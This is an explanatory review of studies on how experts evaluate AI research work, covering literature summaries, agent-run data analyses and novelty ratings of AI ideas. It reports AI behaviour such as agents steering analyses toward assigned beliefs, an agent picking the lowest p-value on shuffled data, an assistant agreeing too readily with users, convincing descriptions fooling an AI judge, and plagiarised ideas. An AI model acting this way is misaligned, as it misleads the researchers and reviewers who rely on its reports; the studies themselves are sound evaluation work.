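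This design is sensible, but it doesn't count a profile as missing if both searches missed it. It also tests only for missing profiles, which are the easiest things to find and verify. The omissions that matter most are practical benefits, for which the study has no such test. Arvan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how complete the record of those benefits is.

To measure omissions, researchers need a list of what a good answer should contain that doesn't come from the AI. *ResearchQA* (2025) draws up such checklists from survey articles, in which specialists review a whole field. The highest-ranking of the 18 systems it tested fully covered fewer than 11% of the checklist items about citations, 48% of those about limitations and 49% of those about comparisons. An expert could accept every sentence of such an answer without noticing what it left out.

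An existing review can also serve as the list. *Human researchers are superior to large language models* tested language models on repeating the literature search for a published review of a prostate cancer therapy and extracting data from the 18 articles it included. This comparison works well for finding what the models missed, but it can't show that people are better at these two tasks, because the human review is the answer key and a model that finds a paper or number the reviewers missed is marked wrong.

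### From extracting facts to weighing evidence

Another way to find omissions is to have experts do the whole task themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (August 2026) describes such a test at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. The researchers chose 24 papers on whether a virus similar to one that causes mammary tumours in mice causes breast cancer in humans. Seven experts answered a long questionnaire about the papers, with three experts per paper, and four language models answered the same questions. The experts did not see the models' answers, so agreement among the experts is about the papers, not the AI.

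| Type of question | Answers compared | At least two of three experts agreed | No two agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 336 | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| Graded scale | 96 | 80.2% | 19.8% |
| Select all that apply (derived) | 56 | 34% | 66% |

All three experts agreed on most multiple-choice items. They directly contradicted each other in 4 of 336 cases (1.2%), for example when one concluded that a paper's findings supported the virus as a cause of cancer and another that they refuted it.

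Experts seem to agree less about a paper's worth than about its contents. All 26 multiple-choice items on which no two experts agreed required judgement: whether the sample was large enough (6), whether the results applied to African populations (5) and whether the paper met various criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer (15). Similarly, in their written answers, experts gave similar reasons for considering a paper relevant, but their lists of its methodological strengths and limitations had little in common. These lists rarely conflicted. The experts had noticed different things, which is another reason not to rely on one reviewer to find every omission.

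The table exaggerates the fall in agreement, though, because graded scales produce more disagreement whatever they ask about. Three people choosing at random will all give different answers 48% of the time with five options, 22% with three and never with two. In 15 of the 19 cases without agreement, the three ratings were next to each other on the scale. On the select-all questions, which asked for the reasons behind a judgement, some experts ticked "appropriate methodology" where others ticked the opposite. The researchers attribute this to the format and excluded these questions from their analysis.

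There is also no agreement figure for the purely factual questions, such as those about a paper's title and study sample, because the researchers considered them objective and had only one person answer them. Ratings of the strength of the evidence, which depend more on judgment, were among the most consistent on the graded scales. The least consistent was a total score for ten separate criteria, in which small differences can add up.

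Krippendorff's alpha for the multiple-choice questions was only 0.34, far below the usual minimum of 0.67. The researchers disregarded it as misleading because at least two experts had agreed on 92.3% of the items. That standard is easy to meet, since at least two of any three people will always agree on a yes-or-no question.

GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, by the researchers' own measures. In a closer look at 75 written answers, there were many omissions and few inventions. Each model had 64 to 68 omissions compared with the three experts' combined answers. The two larger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented or distorted nothing. Each model also made 51 to 62 correct points that none of the experts had made.

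The researchers considered two omissions the most severe. In each, a model (GPT-5 in one case, GPT-5 Nano in the other) did not count a paper as helping to meet a criterion for a cancer-causing microbe, although all three experts did.

The models also overlooked faults in the papers. A human evaluator had found 13 internal contradictions, which had little effect on the papers' reliability. GPT-5 found one of them when the researchers gave it the full papers, and 12 when they showed it only the relevant passages. It could evidently recognise contradictions but missed most of them in a long text, and a reader of its summary would have had no reason to suspect them.

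### How much of a climate draft survived

*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) followed a whole report from draft to final version, whereas experts in the two studies above judged or wrote short, separate items. Google DeepMind built an assistant based on its Gemini models, and 13 climate scientists used it to assess the stability of a system of Atlantic currents that carries heat northward. This subject is hard to summarise because the evidence on whether the currents are close to collapse is contradictory.

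The assistant wrote an outline, the scientists revised it, and the assistant expanded the revised outline into a draft of 131 sentences. The scientists turned the draft into a report of 288 sentences. Including work on the outline, they spent about 46 hours and went through 104 versions. They estimated that a comparable report would normally take 100 to 200 hours.

Buck and colleagues matched the sentences of the draft with those of the final report and calculated two figures:

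- Retention is the share of draft sentences whose theme also appears in the final report. It was 123 of 131, or 93.9%.
- Intervention is the share of final sentences with no counterpart in the draft. It was 168 of 288, or 58.3%.

A sentence counts toward the 93.9% retained even if the scientists reversed its meaning, so the figure is not an acceptance rate. In the draft, the assistant wrote that there was a scientific consensus that the currents were weakening, and that human influence was a significant cause. In the final version, the evidence suggests that they "may have weakened" since the mid-20th century. The scientists also lowered the confidence in human influence as the cause of a long-term decline from medium to low. Buck and colleagues describe these as the two most consequential corrections, yet neither changed the sentence's theme. Retention was also likely to be high because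 the assistant had written the draft from an outline that the scientists had already corrected.

The AI assistant also wrote part of the new 58.3%. The scientists made about 80% of their revisions by giving it instructions, and a rough estimate made with Gemini is that the AI wrote a quarter of the revised content. But the scientists decided what was missing. They added measurements suggesting that the currents had been more stable than previously thought, explained physical mechanisms that the assistant had mentioned only vaguely, and increased the number of references from 26 to 67.

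In a survey afterwards, none of the 13 scientists completely trusted the assistant to represent uncertainty and conflicting evidence. Four mostly trusted it, five trusted it somewhat but felt it needed heavy verification, and four did not trust it at all. Eight had seen it agree too readily with a user.

The survey also asked about anchoring, meaning here that the AI's first draft narrows what the experts go on to consider. Four scientists agreed that this had happened, three disagreed and six were neutral. Buck and colleagues conclude that anchoring was not a majority concern. These answers are weak evidence against anchoring, because people are poor judges of what they failed to consider, and no comparison group wrote the report without an AI draft. The scientists were also co-authors of the study.

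In an older study, *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) tested the AI's influence more directly. They used PaperQA2, an agent that searches and reads papers, to look for claims in biology papers that other papers contradict. Experts who saw the agent's evidence and reasoning agreed with 70% of the 100 contradictions they checked. In a separate task, experts saw the passages the agent had read but not its reasoning. They agreed with the agent on 60.4% of the claims and with each other on 75.5%. The two tasks are not strictly comparable, because the second also included claims that the agent had not marked as contradicted. Still, the results are consistent with the suspicion that experts accept more of an AI's findings when they read its argument first.

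### Summaries that go further than their sources

The sentence about a scientific consensus is an example of overgeneralising, a kind of overclaiming in which a summary goes beyond the work it cites. It had a citation, so a check that every claim has a reference would have passed it. Buck and colleagues found that the assistant tended to smooth over conflicting evidence and present a single account. When it had to combine temperature ranges from several studies, it sometimes picked one number from one study. Under pressure from a user, it could make the opposite error and give a single dissenting study far more space than it deserved.

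One of the 24 papers in the cancer study compared changes in mouse populations with rates of breast cancer, which can suggest a link but can't show that a virus causes the disease. Gemini 2.5 Pro credited the paper with meeting 8 of the 10 criteria for a cancer-causing microbe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash credited it with all 10, including evidence that preventing the infection prevents the cancer. The researchers concluded that the models had understood the paper but interpreted the criteria much too generously. GPT-5 was far closer to the experts. In Chicago, reviewers rejected some policy benefits for a similar reason. In one case, the agent had presented an opinion article as expert testimony.

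These cases show that overgeneralising happens and that specialists can catch it, but not how often they miss it. A reviewer has to know how far a source's evidence extends. For a claim about consensus, the reviewer has to know the rest of the field, not just the cited paper.

### Comparisons with human writers

All of these faults also occur in human summaries, so several studies have compared the two. Skarlinski and colleagues had PaperQA2 write 240 articles about human genes that already had Wikipedia entries. Experts graded 375 statements from both sets without knowing where each came from. They judged 83.0% of the AI's statements to be cited and supported, compared with 61.5% of Wikipedia's. They also found 12 reasoning errors, a category that includes overgeneralising, in the AI's statements and 26 in Wikipedia's.

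That was a strong result for 2024, and the blind grading makes it more convincing than most. However, a Wikipedia article on a specialised gene is easy to beat, and *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes that the experts judged existing entries rather than writing new ones. Scientists did answer questions themselves in a test of 248 questions whose answers were buried in individual papers. When they gave an answer, PaperQA2 was right 85.2% of the time and the scientists 73.8%, but PaperQA2 declined to answer more than a fifth of the questions. Across all questions, the scores were nearly equal, at 66.0% for PaperQA2 and 67.7% for the scientists.

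Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) tested OpenScholar, a system that searches 45 million papers and writes answers with citations, by having sixteen scientists compare its answers with ones written by experts. According to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026), the scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers 51% of the time. They preferred the AI answers 70% of the time when OpenScholar's search and citation methods were combined with the larger model GPT-4o, but only 32% of the time when GPT-4o was used alone.

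Length may explain part of the preference for the AI's answers. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that answers from the two OpenScholar versions averaged 1,447 and 706 words, while human answers averaged 424. The researchers attribute the preference mainly to the greater breadth and depth of the AI's answers. Breadth and depth help readers who want coverage, but a preference for fuller answers doesn't establish that their claims are more accurate.

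Newer systems score well when compared with each other. In *DeepER-Med* (2026), 11 experts rated four systems' answers to 100 medical questions and judged 77 of DeepER-Med's answers highly accurate, compared with 69 for the best competitor. The test included no human-written answers. When specialists supplied texts for comparison, the human-written texts sometimes still scored higher. In *Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability*, human-written texts on eye medicine scored higher than those from six AI systems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. One system, OpenEvidence, matched the human texts on citations. That study used only four prompts, so it is weak evidence about other fields.

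Preference scores also depend on who is choosing. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had two experts rank AI reports on each of 200 computer science questions. When comparing any two reports, the experts could prefer either one or call a tie, and they agreed only 55.0% of the time. The paper reports 82.9% agreement if a tie against a preference earns half credit, but giving half credit for every disagreement would raise the figure only to 77.5%, so Hwang and colleagues must have used a more generous rule.

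The experts disagreed partly because the six systems were close in quality. They also wanted different things from a report. One expert's rankings mostly followed how relevant and complete the answers were, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims.

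## Whether experts agree on the choices made in a data analysis

An expert can check a literature summary against the papers it cites, but has no such source for checking most choices in a data analysis. Two competent analysts can prepare the same data differently, each with good reasons, and get different answers. An expert reviewing an agent's analysis therefore has to decide whether its choices were acceptable, even if the expert would have made different ones.

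### How much human analysts differ

Researchers study whether experts agree on analysis choices by giving many independent teams the same data and the same question. In the best-known of these many-analyst studies, published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026). The estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93, according to *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026). This means one team estimated that dark-skinned players had slightly lower odds of a red card than light-skinned players, while another estimated that they had almost three times the odds.

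The question leaves many decisions to the analyst. An analyst who suspects that referees react to how physically imposing a player is has to decide whether to control for build and whether body mass index is a fair measure of it. Analysts also have to decide which players to include, how to define dark skin and which statistical model to fit. Seven decisions with three reasonable options each would allow 3⁷ = 2,187 analyses, and there is no statistical rule for choosing one of them.

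Some of the disagreement comes from how teams interpret the question rather than from their methods. One team may estimate an odds ratio and another a difference in probability, and both may call the result the size of the bias. Bertran and colleagues therefore told their AI analysts exactly which quantity to estimate, but the answers still varied widely. On a question about television news and political attitudes, even the analyses that passed an automated audit differed on the direction of the effect.

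In a later many-analyst study, Nate Breznau and colleagues had 73 teams use the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. They also recorded each team's decisions and tested whether these explained the differences in results. Balaji and colleagues report that 95.2% of the variance remained unexplained, so knowing a team's recorded choices would have helped very little in predicting its estimate.

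AI agents' conclusions vary too. For *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026), three data scientists read the 29 original red-card reports and scored each from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They scored 76% of the reports above 50. GPT-5.2-Codex ran 100 analyses and scored its own answers, 86% of them above 50. The human scores were spread fairly evenly, while the agent's clustered around 70 and 40. The comparison is rough because Rewolinski and colleagues deliberately altered the agent's inputs, for example by shuffling the column names or telling it which answer to expect. The red-card data are also famous, and in pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents recalled the published findings instead of analysing the data.

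*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) covers a wider set of studies. When a language model reanalysed the same study several times, the range of its estimates broadly followed the range of human reanalysts' estimates.

### Experts judge each other's choices and GPT-4's

Many-analyst studies show that experts make different choices, but not whether they would accept each other's. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) measured this in *BLADE*. They recruited 11 analysts with an average of six years' experience and used 12 datasets with research questions, including the red-card data. The analysts worked independently and recorded every decision. GPT-4 then proposed further decisions, and the analysts marked their colleagues' decisions and GPT-4's as justified or unjustified.

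Some of the decisions were about which conceptual variables an analysis should take into account, such as a player's build. Others were about transformations, the steps that turn a dataset's columns into usable measures, such as calculating body mass index from height and weight.

| Type of decision | Agreement on experts' decisions | Agreement on GPT-4's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Transformations | 75% | 27% |
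| Conceptual variables | 80% | 13% |

The figures for GPT-4 are too low to be ordinary agreement rates, because two people who answer yes or no at random agree half the time, and three all agree a quarter of the time. Gu and colleagues link the low figures to how few of GPT-4's suggestions won unanimous approval, so the percentages probably count only decisions that every reviewer approved. A suggestion that every reviewer rejected would then lower the figure, even though they agreed about it. If the figures were counted this way, the table mainly shows that experts accepted far fewer of GPT-4's choices than of each other's.

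The comparison also put GPT-4 at a disadvantage, because the researchers showed it the experts' decisions and asked for additional ones after the experts had already made the obvious good choices. They also used its output as a source of unjustifiable decisions for multiple-choice questions. The analysts, however, had proposed what they intended to do. Even so, about a quarter of their transformations did not receive unanimous approval from the other analysts, although all of them were trained and worked from the same description of the same data.

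Newer models make choices much more like the experts'. *CauProphet* (Wu and Lu, 2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the 12 BLADE tasks. With a standard agent design, DeepSeek's choice of statistical model matched the experts' reference analyses 91.7% of the time and its choice of variables 82.9%. The match was only 40.3% for the values its transformations produced and 46.5% for the processing steps. Wu and Lu's own agent design raised these two figures to 48.5% and 61.6%. The best 2024 models matched fewer than 35% of the statistical models and variables, but they were scored differently, so the exact improvement is unknown.

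Software did the matching, and no expert judged whether the unmatched choices were acceptable, though some probably were. DeepSeek-V4-Pro departed furthest from the reference analyses in preparing the data, a step on which the human analysts had not fully agreed.

A sensible-looking analysis also doesn't guarantee a stable answer. Rewolinski and colleagues ran GPT-5.2-Codex 100 times on each of 11 BLADE datasets. They then shuffled the data to destroy any relationship and compared the agent's new answers with the originals. Every dataset got a "yes" from at least one run, but for six of them a "yes" was not well supported, because the average answer was "no" or the answers looked too much like those for the shuffled data. On shuffled data, the agent sometimes reported a strong relationship after trying several tests and relying on the one with the lowest p-value.

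### Opposite conclusions from the same data

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested what happens when AI agents with opposite beliefs analyse the same question. It used four disputed questions: how immigration changes public support for welfare, whether coffee is good or bad for people, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether body mass index depends on the balance of two groups of gut bacteria. For each question, 20 agents were given one belief and 20 the opposite belief. All 160 ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and were told to analyse the data rigorously, but none was told to look for a particular result.

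Each agent worked in ten rounds. It fitted ten statistical models per round, saw the results and decided what to try next. At the end, it picked one of its 100 models as its main finding.

On the immigration question, agents with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report that immigration lowers support for welfare, and those with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report that it raises support. For each additional percentage point of immigrants in the population, the two groups' estimates of the change in support differed by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The gap among 42 human teams from the immigration study was 2.8 percentage points, so the agents' gap was 72% as large. Agents with opposing beliefs also diverged on the other three questions.

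The 72% figure is less precise than it looks. Miao and colleagues classed a human team as anti-immigration if it had strongly believed the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for welfare, so the human gap partly compares teams that expected different results. The agents' gap also depends on how forcefully the researchers worded the beliefs, so different wording would presumably have changed the percentage.

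The researchers also randomly reassigned the immigration figures, which removed any true relationship from the data. The opposing agents still differed by 0.008, two-fifths of the original gap.

The gap was close to zero in the first round, then grew because the agents explored different models and selected final models that fitted their beliefs better than the average model in their last round. On immigration, the choice of measure mattered most. Analyses that used the share of immigrants already in a country mostly gave negative estimates, while those that used the rate of new arrivals tended to give positive ones. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs used the rate of new arrivals more often. Both measures are reasonable, so a reader who saw only one would have no reason to object.

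The agents' notes show that they also interpreted similar evidence differently. Agents on both sides found that simple models gave small negative estimates. One with anti-immigration beliefs treated this as a consistent finding, while one with pro-immigration beliefs suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and decided to adjust for them. This adjustment is good statistical practice, and on average it made a negative estimate more likely, so the agent was not simply choosing whatever would help its case.

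Bertran and colleagues found a weaker effect of belief. In almost 5,000 runs with four models, describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible changed the results only modestly. The results shifted much more when the instructions told agents to look for support. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under instructions that openly encouraged fishing for a result than under the most sceptical instructions.

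The two studies may be compatible. The agents in the study by Miao and colleagues started with stronger beliefs and were told that they trusted their own judgement about which findings were credible. At the start of every round, they were reminded to recall their perspective. They also had 100 results to choose from, and their beliefs made almost no difference until they had begun to see results. Belief alone was enough to bias the agents, but these conditions favoured bias.

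Agents also pass up some chances to pick a convenient result. In an experiment in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), three Claude models received the results of two valid analyses of a drug study, a primary one and a backup. The models rarely or never replaced a failed primary analysis with a backup that had passed. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so once in 402 cases. But switching between two labelled analyses is obvious cheating, while gradually steering 100 models towards an expected answer is much harder to recognise, perhaps even for the analyst doing it.

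### Three reviewers for each analysis

Miao and colleagues then asked whether reviewers could find flaws in these analyses. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160, and the results above cover only those. For human review, the researchers drew 40 analyses at random, ten from each question and five from each belief. Three reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field judged each one. They did not know that an AI had done the work or what it had been told to believe.

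The reviewers saw a structured summary that listed the outcome, the measure of exposure, the sample, the control variables, the model and the method for calculating uncertainty. This is roughly what they would learn from a published paper. They had to fail an analysis if it had an error so serious that nobody should trust the estimate. An analysis could pass if a competent researcher could defend it, even if the reviewer would have made different choices.

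Thirty-one of the 40 analyses (78%) received a pass from at least two of the three reviewers. On average, a reviewer passed 69% of the analyses. Agreement between pairs of reviewers, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.30. Miao and colleagues chose AC1 over Cohen's kappa because most analyses passed.

They don't report raw agreement, but the AC1 formula gives an approximate figure. With an average pass rate of 0.69, the formula's chance term is 2 × 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.43, so

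raw agreement ≈ 0.43 + 0.30 × (1 − 0.43) ≈ 0.60.

If each reviewer passed 69% of the analyses at random, two reviewers would agree 57% of the time (0.69² + 0.31²). The actual reviewers agreed only about three percentage points more often than that, so kappa would be around 0.06. This is an approximation because it treats all reviewers as equally strict and the published AC1 is an average over pairs.

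The same figures allow a rough reconstruction of how the votes fell.

| Reviewers who passed the analysis | Analyses (derived, approximate) | Expected from random votes |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 14 | 13 |
| Two | 17 | 18 |
| One | 7 | 8 |
| None | 2 | 1 |

The two columns are almost identical. If reviewers voted at random, with a 69% chance of passing each analysis, about 77% of the analyses would still get a majority of passes, so the published 78% is not evidence of consensus. In this reconstruction, at least one reviewer found a serious error in 26 of the 40 analyses, but all three reviewers found one in only two analyses.

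Reviewers barely agree about which analyses are flawed, which weakens one of Miao and colleagues' main conclusions, that the opposing results came from methodologically sound analyses. Their evidence does show that a typical reviewer accepts most of these analyses, and that analyses on both sides of each question can pass. But with so little agreement, the reviews cannot establish that the analyses that passed are sound. Reviewers may have missed real errors, flagged errors that weren't there, or applied different standards.

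The summaries may have been part of the problem, since reviewers who can't see the code have to guess many details. Some choices don't appear in a write-up. Balaji and colleagues call these silent decisions, and they have built a tool that lists each choice next to the code that carries it out, so that a person can judge each one. The reviewers' background may also have mattered. The paper calls them domain experts at one point but describes training in statistics, and someone trained in statistics doesn't necessarily know how specialists prefer to measure immigration.

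*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), a much smaller study, also found little agreement between experts. Two experts rated AI analyses of gene activity in lung cancer. The intraclass correlation between their ratings was 0.02 for methodological quality and negative for overall quality. Their overall ratings of the same analysis differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point difference between the two kinds of agent being compared. The sample was small, and the analyses were similar in quality, which lowers the intraclass correlation. Even so, these ratings could hardly have shown which kind of agent was better.

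### What the m-value adds

A reviewer who sees one finished analysis can't tell whether it was the first of 100 tried or was chosen from the 100 because it had the most convenient result. Miao and colleagues propose a measure of this called the m-value. The m stands for multiverse, which is what statisticians call the full set of reasonable analyses.

They start by running many agents with opposing and neutral beliefs on one question and keeping every model that the agents fit, including the ones they would not have reported. An AI reviewer removes models with serious errors. The m-value shows how extreme a reported result is among those that remain. For a reported result t,

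m = 2 × the smaller of (share of results ≤ t) and (share of results ≥ t).

A result in the middle of the distribution has an m-value near 1, and one in the far tail has an m-value near 0. The m-value is similar in form to a p-value, but it measures how extreme a result is among different analyses of the same data. A p-value measures how often new data, analyzed the same way, would give a result this extreme if there were no real effect.

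For the immigration question, 4,392 models remained. The middle 95% of their results ran from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. Measured in effect size, this range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single model, so the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than sampling people did. One human team had reported a negative effect 12.2 standard errors from zero, but its m-value was 0.03, meaning that only about 66 of the 4,392 models gave a result as far out on the negative side.

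Of 897 results from the human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' collection. The share was 40% among the human teams' statistically significant results and 16.7% among the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial selective reporting.

Selective reporting is one explanation, but the human teams may also have analysed the data in ways that agents rarely do. About 20% of their analyses used a type of model that the agents never fitted. A low m-value shows that an analysis is unusual, but it can still be the best one. If nine agents in ten fail to correct for the same source of bias, the analysis that does correct for it will look extreme.

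The m-value also depends on which agents and instructions produced the collection. Replacing Claude with GPT-5.4 changed little, since the two versions agreed on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the human results. This agreement doesn't show which analyses belong in the collection, which an AI reviewer decides. That reviewer agreed with the majority of the human reviewers on 70% of the 40 analyses, and the human reviewers hardly agreed with each other.

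Even so, the m-value gives readers information they couldn't get from the final report alone. An expert who learns that a result lies in the far tail can ask the analyst to justify the choices that put it there. The whole collection for the immigration question cost only about $100.

### Whether the code followed the plan

Experts agree far more on whether an agent did what it set out to do. Separately from collecting experts' ratings of surprise, Agarwal and colleagues had two annotators judge whether the experiments and code of their agent, AutoDiscovery, matched the stated plan. The annotators judged about 98% valid, and their agreement, measured by AC1, was about 0.97.

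The AC1 of 0.97 is much higher than 0.30, but most of the difference comes from the pass rate. At this pass rate, an AC1 of 0.97 implies raw agreement of about 97%, and two people who each approve 98% of the items must agree on at least 96%. The result therefore gives little information about whether both annotators would notice the same faulty experiment. It does show that a second annotator will almost always confirm that the code followed the plan. In the study by Miao and colleagues, a second reviewer would confirm the first one's verdict on an analysis only about 60% of the time.

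The difference makes sense, because the plan provides the standard for judging the code. If the plan calls for a regression that controls for age, the code either includes age or doesn't. Whether the analysis should control for age depends on what causes what, which the dataset often doesn't show. An agent can pass a check of whether its code follows the plan even if the plan is poor.

In *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for biological image analysis, agreement between a human expert and an AI judge followed a similar pattern. Their kappa was 0.87 on whether an agent had understood its input but only 0.47 on its choice and use of tools. The AI judge passed half of the tool-related items that the expert had marked as failures, often because the agent had described its choices convincingly. This evidence is indirect because it compares a person with a machine, but it also suggests that choices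 are harder to judge than execution.

### Changing one choice at a time in cancer research

Most of these studies used questions from the social sciences or questions chosen because researchers already disagreed about them. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked at 20 published papers based on SEER, a large US cancer registry. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol first tried to reproduce the papers' results and succeeded for 77.4% of 2,190 claims. Most failures came from missing or revised data, and the researchers blamed the agent for only 48 of the 420.

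They then took the 579 findings that the agent had reproduced completely and had several AI systems look for reasonable alternatives to the original choices, such as another way of selecting patients. The systems reran the analysis with an alternative, keeping everything else the same. An AI model scored how much each change affected the paper's conclusions. For 55 of the findings (9.5%), at least one system found a change that scored as major. Two or more systems found such a change for only 14 of those 55.

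One of the paper's authors, who has medical expertise and knows the registry, examined ten of the high-scoring cases in depth. The alternative was probably less defensible than the original choice in two cases and added only a limited qualification in seven. The expert left the remaining case undecided.

One example from the first group is a paper on bone cancer, which reported that death rates did not improve significantly after the 1990s. An AI system selected patients by tumour site instead of using the registry's category, which added 3,974 records and made the improvement significant. The expert judged that the extra records changed which disease the study was about. The open case concerned a rare melanoma of the head and neck. The original paper attributed the rise in this cancer mainly to tumours in the nasal cavity, but a direct comparison found no significant difference between the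 trends for nasal and other tumours (p = 0.46). The expert thought the paper might have overstated its claim, and that settling the matter would take a closer reading and a statistician.

Liu and colleagues conclude that these medical papers are much more robust than the social science examples. Their best evidence is probably a separate test in which two AI agents independently answered each paper's research question. None of the 39 comparable reports contradicted its paper's central conclusion, but this was judged by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also written about half of the reports.

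The contrast between fields is less certain. The robustness test changed one choice at a time, whereas agents in the immigration study could combine many. Nobody had given the agents opposing beliefs. Many of the registry findings are also simple descriptions, such as the average age at diagnosis, which leave less room for choice than estimates of immigration's effect on public opinion.

The expert review provides limited evidence. It covered only ten cases and left one unresolved, so the 95% interval for the share of flagged cases that might matter runs from about 2% to 40%, even if the ten were a random sample. More importantly, a single co-author decided which alternatives were defensible, and reviewers in the study by Miao and colleagues agreed on this kind of judgement only slightly more than expected by chance. A second specialist might have accepted the new way of selecting bone cancer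 patients, and the paper's conclusion about death rates would then depend on which specialist the researchers asked.

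## How experts rate novelty, surprise and interest

A sound analysis can still produce a result that specialists already knew or don't care about, so several studies have asked people whether AI-generated ideas and findings are new, surprising or interesting. These judgements are hard to check. To call an idea new, an expert has to be confident that nobody has published it, and no single paper can confirm that. The expert also can't look up whether the idea is interesting.

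### Blind ratings of AI and human ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared research ideas from an AI agent with ideas from experts in natural language processing (NLP). They recruited more than 100 NLP researchers to write ideas and to review ideas from both sources without knowing which was which. Nobody had carried out any of the research yet. On average, the reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones (p < 0.05) and slightly less feasible.

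Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Ideation Space*, later measured how well the reviewers agreed on the novelty of 98 of the ideas, scored from 1 to 10. Two reviewers' scores for the same idea were identical 19.6% of the time and within one point of each other 49.1% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha for the scores was 0.26, or 0.24 when only their order is counted.

Coming within a point half the time is weaker agreement than it may sound, because the scores clustered around an average of 5.24 and two reviewers would often have come that close by chance. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often.

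| Two scores for | Identical | Within one point | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same idea | 19.6% | 49.1% | 1.80 points |
| Two different ideas (derived) | about 15% | about 43% | about 2.1 points |

The second row assumes that scores follow a bell curve. The average gap between two scores is then 1.13 times their standard deviation, so a gap of 1.80 points means scores for the same idea have a standard deviation of about 1.6. An alpha of 0.258 means disagreement about the same idea makes up 74.2% of the total variance, which gives a total standard deviation of 1.6/√0.742, or about 1.85. Two scores for different ideas should then differ by about 1.13 × 1.85 = 2.1 points. The assumption seems reasonable, because it also predicts that 49% of pairs of scores for the same idea will be within one point of each other.

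Two reviewers' scores for the same idea were therefore only about 0.3 points closer than two reviewers' scores for unrelated ideas. The ideas may have been similar in novelty, since everyone who wrote one was trying to be novel, and alpha falls when the items are alike. Still, a single score is a poor guide to which of these ideas is more novel. Automatic judges don't match these experts' scores closely either, with rank correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 in *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026).

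Random disagreement largely cancels out when researchers average many reviews, so the AI ideas probably did seem more novel to these reviewers. But averaging can't remove an error that most reviewers share. If unusual wording, for example, had made the AI ideas sound more original than they were, collecting more reviews would not have corrected the ratings.

### Scores after researchers carried out the ideas

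*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* acknowledges that even experts find novelty difficult to judge, and proposes a further test in which researchers turn the ideas into full projects. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran that test in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 expert researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from either a human expert or a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper about the experiments. NLP experts then reviewed the papers blind. The human ideas now scored higher than the AI ideas on many measures.

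Random assignment is a major strength of the study, because the researchers could not pick ideas they liked or that suited their skills. But the averages are imprecise, with only 43 projects split between two groups. The reversal is therefore fairly weak evidence that the human ideas were better, and stronger evidence that the AI ideas' early lead didn't carry over into finished research.

The follow-up also leaves open the possibility that the first reviewers were right about novelty but too optimistic about whether the ideas would work. They had read a plan, while the later reviewers read a paper with results, and a paper about a failed method will usually get a poor review however original it is. For someone deciding which AI proposals to fund, such optimism would be as serious a problem as misjudging novelty, because a novelty score given in advance is useful only if it helps predict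 how the research will turn out.

Language models have improved a great deal since these studies, so the size of any gap today is unknown. The problem of rating a plan before anyone has tried it applies equally to newer models.

### Copying that reviewers don't recognise

An idea can also seem new because the reviewer doesn't know where it came from. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi investigated this in their 2025 paper on plagiarism in AI-generated research, *All that glitters is not novel*. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2026) cites their paper for the finding that language models plagiarise too often to ignore.

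Blind review prevents prejudice for or against AI, but it doesn't help reviewers recognise a method from a paper they have never read. A model can also describe an old method in new terms, so a search for the obvious keywords finds nothing.

In *Navigating Ideation Space*, Liu and colleagues describe a case in which a computer program that rates novelty by searching for similar earlier work missed a known method under a different name. The proposal suggested handling conflicting evidence in question answering with "probabilistic opinion pooling", a long-established statistical technique for combining several people's probability estimates. The program did not connect the proposal to the older literature on "linear opinion pooling" and gave it a novelty score of 9.79. The experts gave it 5.67 on average because, according to the paper, they recognised a known technique in a new setting.

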